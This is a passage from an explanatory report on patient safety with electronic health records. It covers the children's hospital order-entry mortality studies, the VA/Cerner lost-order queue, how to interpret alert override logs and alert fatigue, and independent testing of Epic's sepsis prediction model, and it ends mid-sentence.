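Reports can still show that a fault exists. Fierce Healthcare lists outdated order sets, wrong drug names and confusing drop-down menus among the faults that contributed to errors. One of the most frequent problems was that orders never reached their destination, and the same failure later affected thousands of orders at a Veterans Affairs hospital.

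### Three children's hospitals

Three American children's hospitals introduced order entry from the same vendor, Cerner, between 2002 and 2007, and reported very different changes in deaths.

| Hospital and year of launch | Patients compared | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2002 | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle, 2003 | 2,533 children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
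| Stanford, 2007 | 97,495 discharges from the whole hospital | 1.01% | 0.72% |

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital to computerized order entry in six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) compared the 13 months before the launch with the five months after it, expecting to find fewer deaths. After the launch, 36 of 548 transferred children died. At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the launch (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

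Carr and First (2014) note in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* that the hospital had meanwhile recorded significantly fewer drug injuries with the new system. If managers had tracked only drug injuries, they would have judged the launch a success.

The most likely explanation for the deaths is delay. Before the launch, doctors could write orders while a sick child was still on the way. Afterwards, they had to wait until staff had registered the child on arrival. In an interview published as *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said that an order that had taken seconds to write could now take 10 to 20 clicks. Doctors could not enter more orders for a child while a pharmacist was processing one. Nurses had prepared urgent drugs from a dispensing machine near the bed, but then had to wait for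 an order to pass through the computer.

Several of these obstacles came from hospital decisions rather than the software. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, noted that the hospital had also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, separated doctors from nurses while orders were being written, and changed staff roles. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes from that of order entry. But a hospital that buys a system has to make many such decisions to fit it in, and the software and those decisions affect patients together.

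Season may also have contributed. The five months after the launch ran from November to March, while the earlier period covered 13 months. Airway problems were the most common reason for transfer, and winter brings more severe respiratory infections. Adjusting for how ill the children were should have removed some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

### What Seattle and Stanford did differently

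Seattle's leaders consulted their colleagues in Pittsburgh before launching their own system. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) describes how Seattle used standard order sets so that doctors could enter common groups of orders faster. The leaders also kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Each measure addressed a delay or a breakdown in communication that Pittsburgh had experienced.

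Del Beccaro and colleagues compared the 13 months before the launch with the 13 months after it, which reduces the influence of season. The death rate in the intensive care unit fell slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. Assuming about the same number of patients in each period, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.3 percentage points to a rise of about 0.7. The researchers also examined the first five months separately, to match the Pittsburgh study, and again found no increase.

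Only 284 of the Seattle patients were transfers, and they were much sicker than Pittsburgh's. Before the launch, 9.6% of them died, compared with 2.8% in Pittsburgh. Seattle's study covered only intensive care, while Pittsburgh's transfers also went to the emergency department and ordinary wards. Seven specialists reviewed both studies in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) and called them "almost non-comparable". The Seattle study shows that a hospital can introduce the same product without a rise in deaths, but it doesn't show which of the precautions mattered, or whether Pittsburgh's transferred children would have been safe in Seattle.

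Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford launched order entry in November 2007. Over the next 18 months the adjusted death rate was 20% lower than in the preceding years, or about 36 fewer deaths than expected. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true change could have been tiny. In the hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), lead researcher Christopher Longhurst stressed that the result was a correlation. During the same period the hospital also introduced rapid response teams, changed staffing in intensive care and started a training programme for new nurses.

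Stanford's preparation is more instructive than its death rate. Longhurst said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the hospital's board tracked 32 measures of the project. These included deaths, which the team added because of the Pittsburgh results, verbal orders, and the time from an urgent order to its result. To get a baseline for that time, staff had to time the work by hand while the hospital still used paper.

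Drug injuries did not change significantly at Stanford, but urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results arrived faster. Longhurst suggested that faster treatment might explain some of the fall in deaths, and that slower treatment might explain the rise in Pittsburgh. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the main effect of order entry on these children had little to do with the prescribing errors it was meant to prevent.

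A before-and-after study of one hospital cannot isolate the software's effect, however carefully researchers adjust for illness, because the software, the new working arrangements and the staff's inexperience all start on the same date. Longhurst said that the extra deaths in Pittsburgh all came in the first three months. That timing suggests inexperience or early faults, but winter infections also peak in those months.

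Larger collections of studies are more reassuring. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a 2024 review, covered 54 studies. Deaths fell significantly after hospitals adopted electronic records in 23 of them, did not change significantly in 29, and rose in two. But hospitals with bad launches may be less willing to publish. In *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) congratulated the Pittsburgh team on its courage and warned that similar setbacks were common elsewhere.

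### The Veterans Affairs queue

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, began replacing its own electronic health record with a Cerner product in 2017. The first hospital to switch was the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022.

A fault there sent thousands of orders to a list that hospital staff did not know existed, according to *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG). A doctor who ordered an X-ray or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down menu that included every location in the hospital, even those that Cerner had not matched to that type of order. If the doctor picked an unmatched location, the software showed the order as successful but sent it to the "unknown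 queue", where the department that was supposed to act on it could not see it.

The old record system would have rejected such an order and alerted the doctor. By June 2021, the new system had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 other orders.

Patients noticed the problem first, when some asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. On the fourth day after the launch, a radiology technician reported the missing orders to Cerner, whose support staff found more than 2,000 of them the next day. Hospital staff had to cancel and re-enter every one by hand, using lists that Cerner sent each day.

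Permanent fixes took much longer:

- In September 2021, almost 11 months after the first report, Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu.
- In February 2022 it added an alert for doctors who tried to use one.
- In March 2022 hospital staff could at last produce their own list of the stranded orders.

None of this emptied the queue. On the morning of 23 June 2022 the inspectors found 522 orders in it, but later that day the head of the department's records programme told them that it held 28 on average.

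In 1,286 assessments, the department's clinical reviewers identified 149 cases of harm. They classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went into the queue and nobody made the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized. The inspectors did not independently verify the reviewers' data.

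Cerner had reason to expect problems with the queue. Its customers had discussed it on a company forum since at least 2014, and one of its managers said that every client had one. VA OIG found no evidence that Cerner gave the department usable information about the queue before the launch. Cerner later produced a document stating that a VA official had approved the queue in January 2020, but the official and their supervisor both said they had not known about it.

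The department's deputy secretary disputed much of the report, blaming mainly human error. The deputy secretary also objected to counting the radiology orders as unfilled and asked for a comparison with how many orders had gone astray under the old record. That comparison would have helped show whether the new record was worse overall, but it would not excuse confirming an order on screen when the system couldn't deliver it. The radiology objection has some merit, because radiology staff with a particular level of access could find the orders elsewhere in the system, though they had to deal with each one by hand.

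The response also noted that hospital leaders in the region strongly opposed removing the queue. They had a point, since a list of undeliverable orders is a sensible safeguard if someone checks it every day, but the people in Spokane who needed to check it didn't know it existed.

In a separate inspection of the Spokane launch, VA OIG found that the data transfer had left medication lists inaccurate and that the new record had wrongly discontinued some prescriptions. Staff reported problems through a ticket system, but VA OIG described difficulties in tracking and resolving the tickets, some of which indicated possible dangers to patients. In February 2024, federal watchdogs warned that the medication records of nearly 250,000 patients might contain mistakes because of conflicts with the new software (Shane, 2024, *More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA’s health records system*).

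### The pause and the second rollout

In 2023 the department largely paused launches of the record at additional hospitals to make improvements. Hospitals that already had the record kept using it, whereas Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles had withdrawn its order entry system entirely two decades earlier. One more hospital went live in March 2024, bringing the total to six.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) resumed launches of its Oracle electronic health record in 2026, at a much faster pace than before. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony on 18 November 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports launches at 13 hospitals in six months. They included four in Ohio and Kentucky in June (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*) and three in Indiana in August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). The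 VA plans 26 more in 2027.

Early signs are fairly good. VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, which the officials took to mean that the hospitals could serve veterans about as well as before. VA credits standard procedures that every site now follows. But it had not finished surveying users, who are most likely to know about workarounds and lost orders. It also had not fully carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2020, and it still lacked a complete schedule of the work.

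Other reports from the same month give reasons for caution. Oliverio (2026) writes in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* that auditors were still waiting for the calculations behind the programme's $56.5 billion cost estimate. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, Oliverio reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. This is one person's account, but the inspectors had documented unresolved clinical problems in Spokane four years earlier.

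### Staging a launch and watching it

A staged launch limits how many patients a fault can affect only if the gap between stages is longer than the hospital needs to find and correct the fault. In Spokane, a technician reported missing orders within four days, but a national patient safety team did not arrive until the following May, and the review of harm to patients began in June. During those eight months, the new record was live at only one VA hospital. In 2026, about eleven weeks separated the Ohio and Kentucky launches from the Indiana ones. That may be long enough for a mature system whose faults are well known, but it would have been too short for the fixes Spokane needed.

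Deaths accumulate too slowly to be a reliable warning, even when the harm is large. After order entry launched in Pittsburgh, about 110 transferred children arrived each month. At the earlier rate, three of them would have died, but on average seven did. One month that bad would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and two months at that level about 0.5% of the time, so a hospital that watched only deaths might have waited two months before it was confident that something was wrong. An observer in the intensive care unit could have seen on the first day that doctors could not order drugs for a child who was still in the ambulance.

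This is the best argument for putting observers on the wards during a launch. They should time urgent treatment from the decision to the dose and compare it with times that staff recorded under the old system. They should also look for handwritten lists, shared logins and phone calls to check whether an order has arrived, which are signs that people no longer trust the system or are working around it. They should visit more than once, because the Brigham's potassium fault was still producing errors in the second measurement period, and some workarounds become habits only after the launch team has left.

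The choice of wards for the first stage also matters. Carcillo thought that Pittsburgh's system suited patients on general wards, who can usually wait a few minutes for a drug. A pilot limited to those wards would probably have gone well without showing much about how the system would work in intensive care. Emergency departments, intensive care units and transfers between hospitals need their own rehearsals, including a way to get drugs in an emergency without the computer. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* cites another study, of 1,291 children in intensive care, that found no change in deaths. The study's researchers partly credited tailoring the system to each unit.

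Routine checks should catch some faults before they reach a patient. Before a launch, testers can place a dummy order for every combination of test and location on the menu and confirm with the receiving department that it arrived. After the launch, the hospital can compare the number of orders sent and received each day and make a named person responsible for explaining any difference. The same check would suit Epic's planned charting tool, which is meant to prepare orders from a conversation between doctor and patient. Observers would need to follow those orders to their destination too, and see whether doctors read them before signing.

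## Alert logs and the overriding of warnings

Electronic health records can log alerts for as long as they run, whereas observers can stay on a ward for a few weeks at most. Researchers have used these logs to study millions of warnings, and in most studies clinicians overrode more than half. To judge whether that is a problem, researchers would also need to know whether the warnings were right and what happened to the patients, which the logs mostly leave out.

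### What a log contains

The log of an interruptive alert typically stores the rule that fired, the patient, the clinician, the button the clinician pressed and any reason the clinician gave. Time stamps show how long the clinician took to respond. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, which tested an alert about treating sinusitis, reported a median response time of seven seconds. A clinician could read a short warning in that time, but the response time alone doesn't show whether anyone read it.

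Passive alerts leave fewer records. At Heidelberg University Hospital, doctors open a separate window to see them. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* explains that the system does not record whether anyone has viewed, accepted or overridden an alert.

The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. Clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and the most common choice was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Of the 13,461 reasons that clinicians typed in, 68% were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

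A sensible reason for overriding an alert may still be untrue. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a chart review of 121 acceptable overrides of drug interaction alerts in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient. The monitoring took place after only 43 of those overrides (35.5%).

Logs can also miss what the clinician does next. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department, where doctors often dropped an order after an alert and then placed it again. The log counted these alerts as heeded. The researchers reviewed the charts for 382 alerts and counted any repeat of the order within 48 hours as an override. The log listed 182 of the alerts as heeded, but the chart review found 355 overrides in all, so doctors had overridden at least 155 of those 182.

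An alert can also improve care even when doctors override it most of the time. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, followed an alert that suggested treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Primary care doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Clicking "accept" only put the suggested orders in a basket, and doctors signed about a third of those. Yet in the randomised trial of the alert, 49.9% of patients in the alert group received care that matched the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of the control group, and blood pressure improved significantly. Samal and colleagues infer that some doctors dismissed the alert and then followed its advice elsewhere in the record.

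### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts alone, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

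Most studies take the override rate from logs, but Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, measured it by observing prescribers in person on English cardiology wards. The table compares their rate with rates from other settings.

| Setting | Alerts | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
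| Two hospitals in Riyadh | All drug alerts | 95.2% | Alsaidan and colleagues |
| Seoul emergency department | Passive drug alerts | 92.9% | Park and colleagues |
| Three English cardiology wards | Drug alerts | 69% | Bell, Garfield and colleagues |
| American primary care | Serious drug interactions | 60.2% | *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* |
| American primary care | Blood pressure in kidney disease | 59.6% | Samal and colleagues |

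These rates are not directly comparable. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, whereas an earlier study of the same department, based only on the log, found a rate of 61.9%. The mix of alerts also affects the rates. In Riyadh, almost 80% of alerts warned about duplicate drugs, and a doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several of them. Inpatient prescribing there generated 323 alerts for every 100 drug orders.

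Clinicians can respond differently to the same warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about ibuprofen-like painkillers for patients whose genetic tests showed that they break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall. Emergency clinicians overrode 4%, while those in family and internal medicine overrode 52%. The override rate was 60% for patients who had used such a painkiller before and about 4% for those who had not.

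### Whether the overrides were right

Reviewers judge an override by reading the patient's chart and deciding, using written criteria, whether the clinician had a good reason. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers approved from 29.4% to 100% of overrides, depending on the study. For interaction alerts, O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

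Some of this variation depends on the type of alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides at one American institution. Almost all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of kidney and age alerts were not. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* also found that doctors had good reason for only 29.4% of 289 overrides of kidney alerts.

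The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Riyadh, reviewers approved 62% of overrides for one type of allergy alert and 43% for another. They approved 79.5% of overrides overall, but that is a poor estimate for the hospitals because they sampled similar numbers of most alert types. Only 37 of the 307 alerts they reviewed were duplicate-drug alerts.

A high approval rate for overrides can also mean that the alerts are poor. Poly and colleagues list two intensive care studies with the same lead researcher. Reviewers approved 27% of overrides of kidney alerts from 2009 to 2011, and 87.5% from 2016 to 2017. Doctors may have become better at judging when to override, but it is just as possible that the alerts had become less relevant, so overriding them was more often correct.

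Inappropriate overrides seem more dangerous than appropriate ones. In the later of those studies, reviewers found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This association doesn't prove that the overrides caused the injuries, since a doctor who dismisses a sound warning may be treating a patient with few good options. Still, the difference is evidence that some of the warnings identified real risks.

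The reviewers' judgements are uncertain. Reviewers on most teams in Poly and colleagues' review agreed closely, with scores of 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Park and colleagues' reviewers had an agreement score of only 0.28 when they judged doctors' responses.

An invented example shows why hospitals need such reviews anyway. Suppose two alerts each fire 1,000 times, and doctors override each one 900 times. Alert A warns that an antibiotic is dangerous with warfarin. Doctors override it in the 900 cases where they have already arranged extra blood tests, and change the order in the 100 cases where they had overlooked the danger. Alert B reports a duplicate drug whenever a doctor combines tablet strengths to make up one dose. It is wrong every time, and the 100 doctors who obey it cancel a tablet that the patient needs.

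| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Times fired | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Dangerous orders corrected | 100 | 0 |
| Correct orders spoiled | 0 | 100 |

At seven seconds per alert, A and B each take clinicians just under two hours. A hospital that retired every alert with a 90% override rate would lose A as well as B. If tired doctors dismissed nine in ten of A's warnings at random, they would miss 90 of the 100 dangerous orders, but the override rate would still be 90%.

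### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Many alerts are irrelevant. Park and colleagues judged only 7.3% of their 382 alerts relevant to the patient, and 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. They chose frequently overridden alerts, which probably makes the system look worse than it was, but doctors in that department had good reason to expect the next alert to be useless.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two other explanations for overrides. They analysed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,203 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer of the alerts they received. If clinicians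 were growing used to an alert, their acceptance of it should start high and then fall.

With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of these repeats, and clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 87.9% of the time.

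Neither result proves that alerts wore the clinicians out. A doctor who has time for only one reminder per visit will accept one in three when three appear and one in four when four appear, a 25% drop in the acceptance rate with no change in attention. Ignoring reminders may also cause repeats, rather than result from them. If a reminder about an overdue test returns until someone orders the test, clinicians who ignore reminders will see more repeats.

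Ancker and colleagues found no link between how often clinicians accepted alerts and how many patients or visits they had in a year. Annual counts are a crude measure of workload, and they are little help in judging whether a doctor dismisses more alerts when running an hour late than on a quiet morning.

A correct and important alert can still arrive when the clinician can't use it. The blood pressure alert that Samal and colleagues studied appeared when the doctor opened the chart, often before the doctor had spoken to the patient. One doctor responded, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is Epic's term for such an alert). A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening charts "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to update a resuscitation plan at that moment. *A Systematic Approach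 to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that fires if doctors begin their part of the check on patients' home medications before the pharmacist has finished.

Evidence is mixed on whether attention to alerts fades with time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and saw an early peak and decline in only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of the painkiller alerts in the genetic-test study stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. But in a trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The near hard stop in the Pennsylvania warfarin trial also lost some of its effect after three months.

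### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition precise enough to determine whether fatigue was present. They found one, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

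Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue differently, as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other influences. Appropriate responses include both heeding sound warnings and dismissing bad ones. By this measure, a doctor who correctly overrides 95% of alerts month after month shows no fatigue, while one whose override rate stays at 60% does if the overrides increasingly include warnings that mattered.

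Comparing override rates across types of alert can help show whether clinicians are still reading them, because tired clinicians should dismiss every type at a similar rate. In the later intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. They may have misjudged the kidney alerts, but they were evidently not dismissing every alert.

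Nobody has yet tested the proposed measure, and it may miss fatigue in hospitals that have used alerts for years. The clinicians studied by Ancker and colleagues accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. If they were already fatigued when measurement began, their responses had little room to get worse, so the measure would not detect their fatigue. It suits a new feature better because the hospital can set the baseline soon after launch. The amount of reviewing is also manageable, since the sample-size formula used for trials gives about 200 reviewed alerts in each period to detect a fall in appropriate responses from 90% to 80%.

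### Reducing the number of alerts

Hospitals can sort alerts by severity. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used three tiers for drug interactions. For a life-threatening combination, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs. For a serious one, the doctor could cancel the order or give a reason for continuing. Less serious ones produced only a passive alert. Doctors accepted 40% of the middle-tier alerts, compared with about 11% of high-severity interaction alerts in an older study where the threshold for alerting was too low. The two studies were in different settings, so tiering may not explain the whole difference. Even with tiers, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate, although the sample came only from the doctors who overrode most often.

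Narrower triggers prevent false alarms. A rule can check the dose, a recent blood test or a genetic result before it issues an alert. A drug-interaction rule can also check whether the patient is still taking both drugs, because, as *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) points out, rules that search a fixed, broad period produce false positives. The low override rate for the genetic-test alerts is consistent with a benefit from narrower triggers, though no comparison with a broader version of the same alert confirms it. Ancker and colleagues favour another option, suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient.

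Removing alerts has had modest measured effects. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it dropped irrelevant interaction alerts. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports no significant change in what doctors prescribed after two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, were removed. In the accompanying survey, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them.

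Passive alerts avoid interrupting people, but people may not notice them. In the sinusitis study, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% while the alert ran silently to 30% once it interrupted the prescriber. Other care for sinusitis hardly changed, so a general improvement in care probably doesn't explain the rise. The study did not test a passive alert, which might have worked nearly as well or had no effect.

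The main objection to all these measures is that a hospital may remove the one warning that would have saved a patient. That fear is reasonable, but it depends on the alerts preventing harm now. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

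A hospital can test whether retiring an alert would harm patients by running it silently and having a pharmacist read the charts of patients it would have flagged. If the pharmacist finds no harm in 300 charts, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%, or 130 cases for 13,000 alerts a month. That rate is tolerable for a needless duplicate but not for a fatal interaction, so severe alerts need a much larger review before a committee retires them.

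### Acceptance of AI suggestions

Vendors can easily report how often clinicians accept an AI feature's suggestions. This rate doesn't measure accuracy or benefit, though a high figure looks like success. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed a suggested drug order by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on the medication list and wrote that they had never taken it, but the log recorded the order as an accepted suggestion.

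Automation bias makes the problem worse. Suppose a charting tool prepares 1,000 orders a month and doctors sign 950. If an update raises the number of wrong orders from 30 to 60 and the doctors are no longer checking closely, they may still sign 950. A hospital that tracked only the acceptance rate would then miss the increase in errors.

Low acceptance is also ambiguous, especially for tools that predict rare events. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* tested a model on 60,251 patient-days in children's intensive care, with 504 critical events, or about one every 120 patient-days. Even a model that raised only one alert per ten patient-days would produce about 12 alerts for each event, regardless of whether it identified the right children. Clinicians would be correct to take no action on most of them, as with many false alarms from Epic's sepsis model.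 The study also tested blocking repeat alerts for the same patient for 12 or 24 hours after an alert.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking several measures instead of a single override rate, including how many alerts each role receives, whether staff can act on them, how quickly they respond and what happens to patients afterwards. At the Brigham, by contrast, Khan and Schnipper found that the information systems administration counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of its effect on clinicians or patients.

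For an AI feature, the most useful addition would be a regular review in which someone judges accepted and rejected suggestions from the chart, without knowing which were which. The hospital would then compare those judgements with what the clinicians did. A rise in wrong suggestions would indicate a problem with the tool. If the tool's accuracy hadn't changed but clinicians were accepting more of its wrong suggestions, that would indicate they were paying less attention.

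## Independent tests of vendors' prediction models

Alert logs seldom show whether a warning was right, but researchers can check a risk score by comparing it with what later happened to the patients. Epic's sepsis model is the best-studied example. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when a University of Michigan team published a large independent test in 2021.

### How hospitals came to use Epic's sepsis model

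Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague, so a reliable warning would be valuable.

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model combines weighted data from the chart, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses, into a score from 0 to 100, and recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes. According to *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), Epic counted a patient as a sepsis case if the chart contained a diagnosis along with a sepsis-specific order or a completed charting form, and trained the model to predict the point six hours earlier.

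Epic did not charge for the model, and it rewarded hospitals for adopting such tools. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million through an "honor roll" programme launched in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model or their own. A news story in the AI Incident Database reported that 170 customers used Epic's model. Some of them had a financial reason to use it, so its popularity is weak evidence that it worked.

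### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores have an AUC of 1. Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

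With alerts set at a score of six, which was within Epic's recommended range, the hospitalisations divided as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the hospitalisations it flagged, 12% involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

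Most of those 843 patients had received antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 had not, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations.

Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that a real deployment needs. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

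The 183 patients count in the model's favour, if a hospital can manage 38 evaluations for each of them. The argument about tuning is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. A different threshold also cannot improve the AUC, which measures how well the score ranks patients across all thresholds.

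### Why most flags are wrong

Positive predictive value falls when a condition is rare, as in the earlier example of a sepsis score. To calculate it, a hospital needs the condition's prevalence (how common it is), the tool's sensitivity and the tool's specificity, which is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Among N patients, the tool produces:

- N × prevalence × sensitivity true flags
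- N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) false flags

Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N and gives:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

In Michigan, sepsis prevalence was 6.6%, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 82.9%, which gives a positive predictive value of 12%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that value would be about 4% in a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis, and 33% in a unit where 20% did.

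The same calculation in odds shows that a flag added little. Before a flag, the Michigan patients' odds of sepsis were about 1 to 14. A flag multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 1.9, raising them to about 1 to 7. For half of all flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 14. At the same 33% sensitivity, the model could then flag only 2.3% of patients without sepsis, instead of 17%.

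### What counts as sepsis

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so every validation depends on a definition. Singh objected that Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's intervention. A model trained this way predicts whether and when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

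Singh said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The definition seems to matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the same model that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

Epic later retrained its model on Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, the company said that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, applying three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters:

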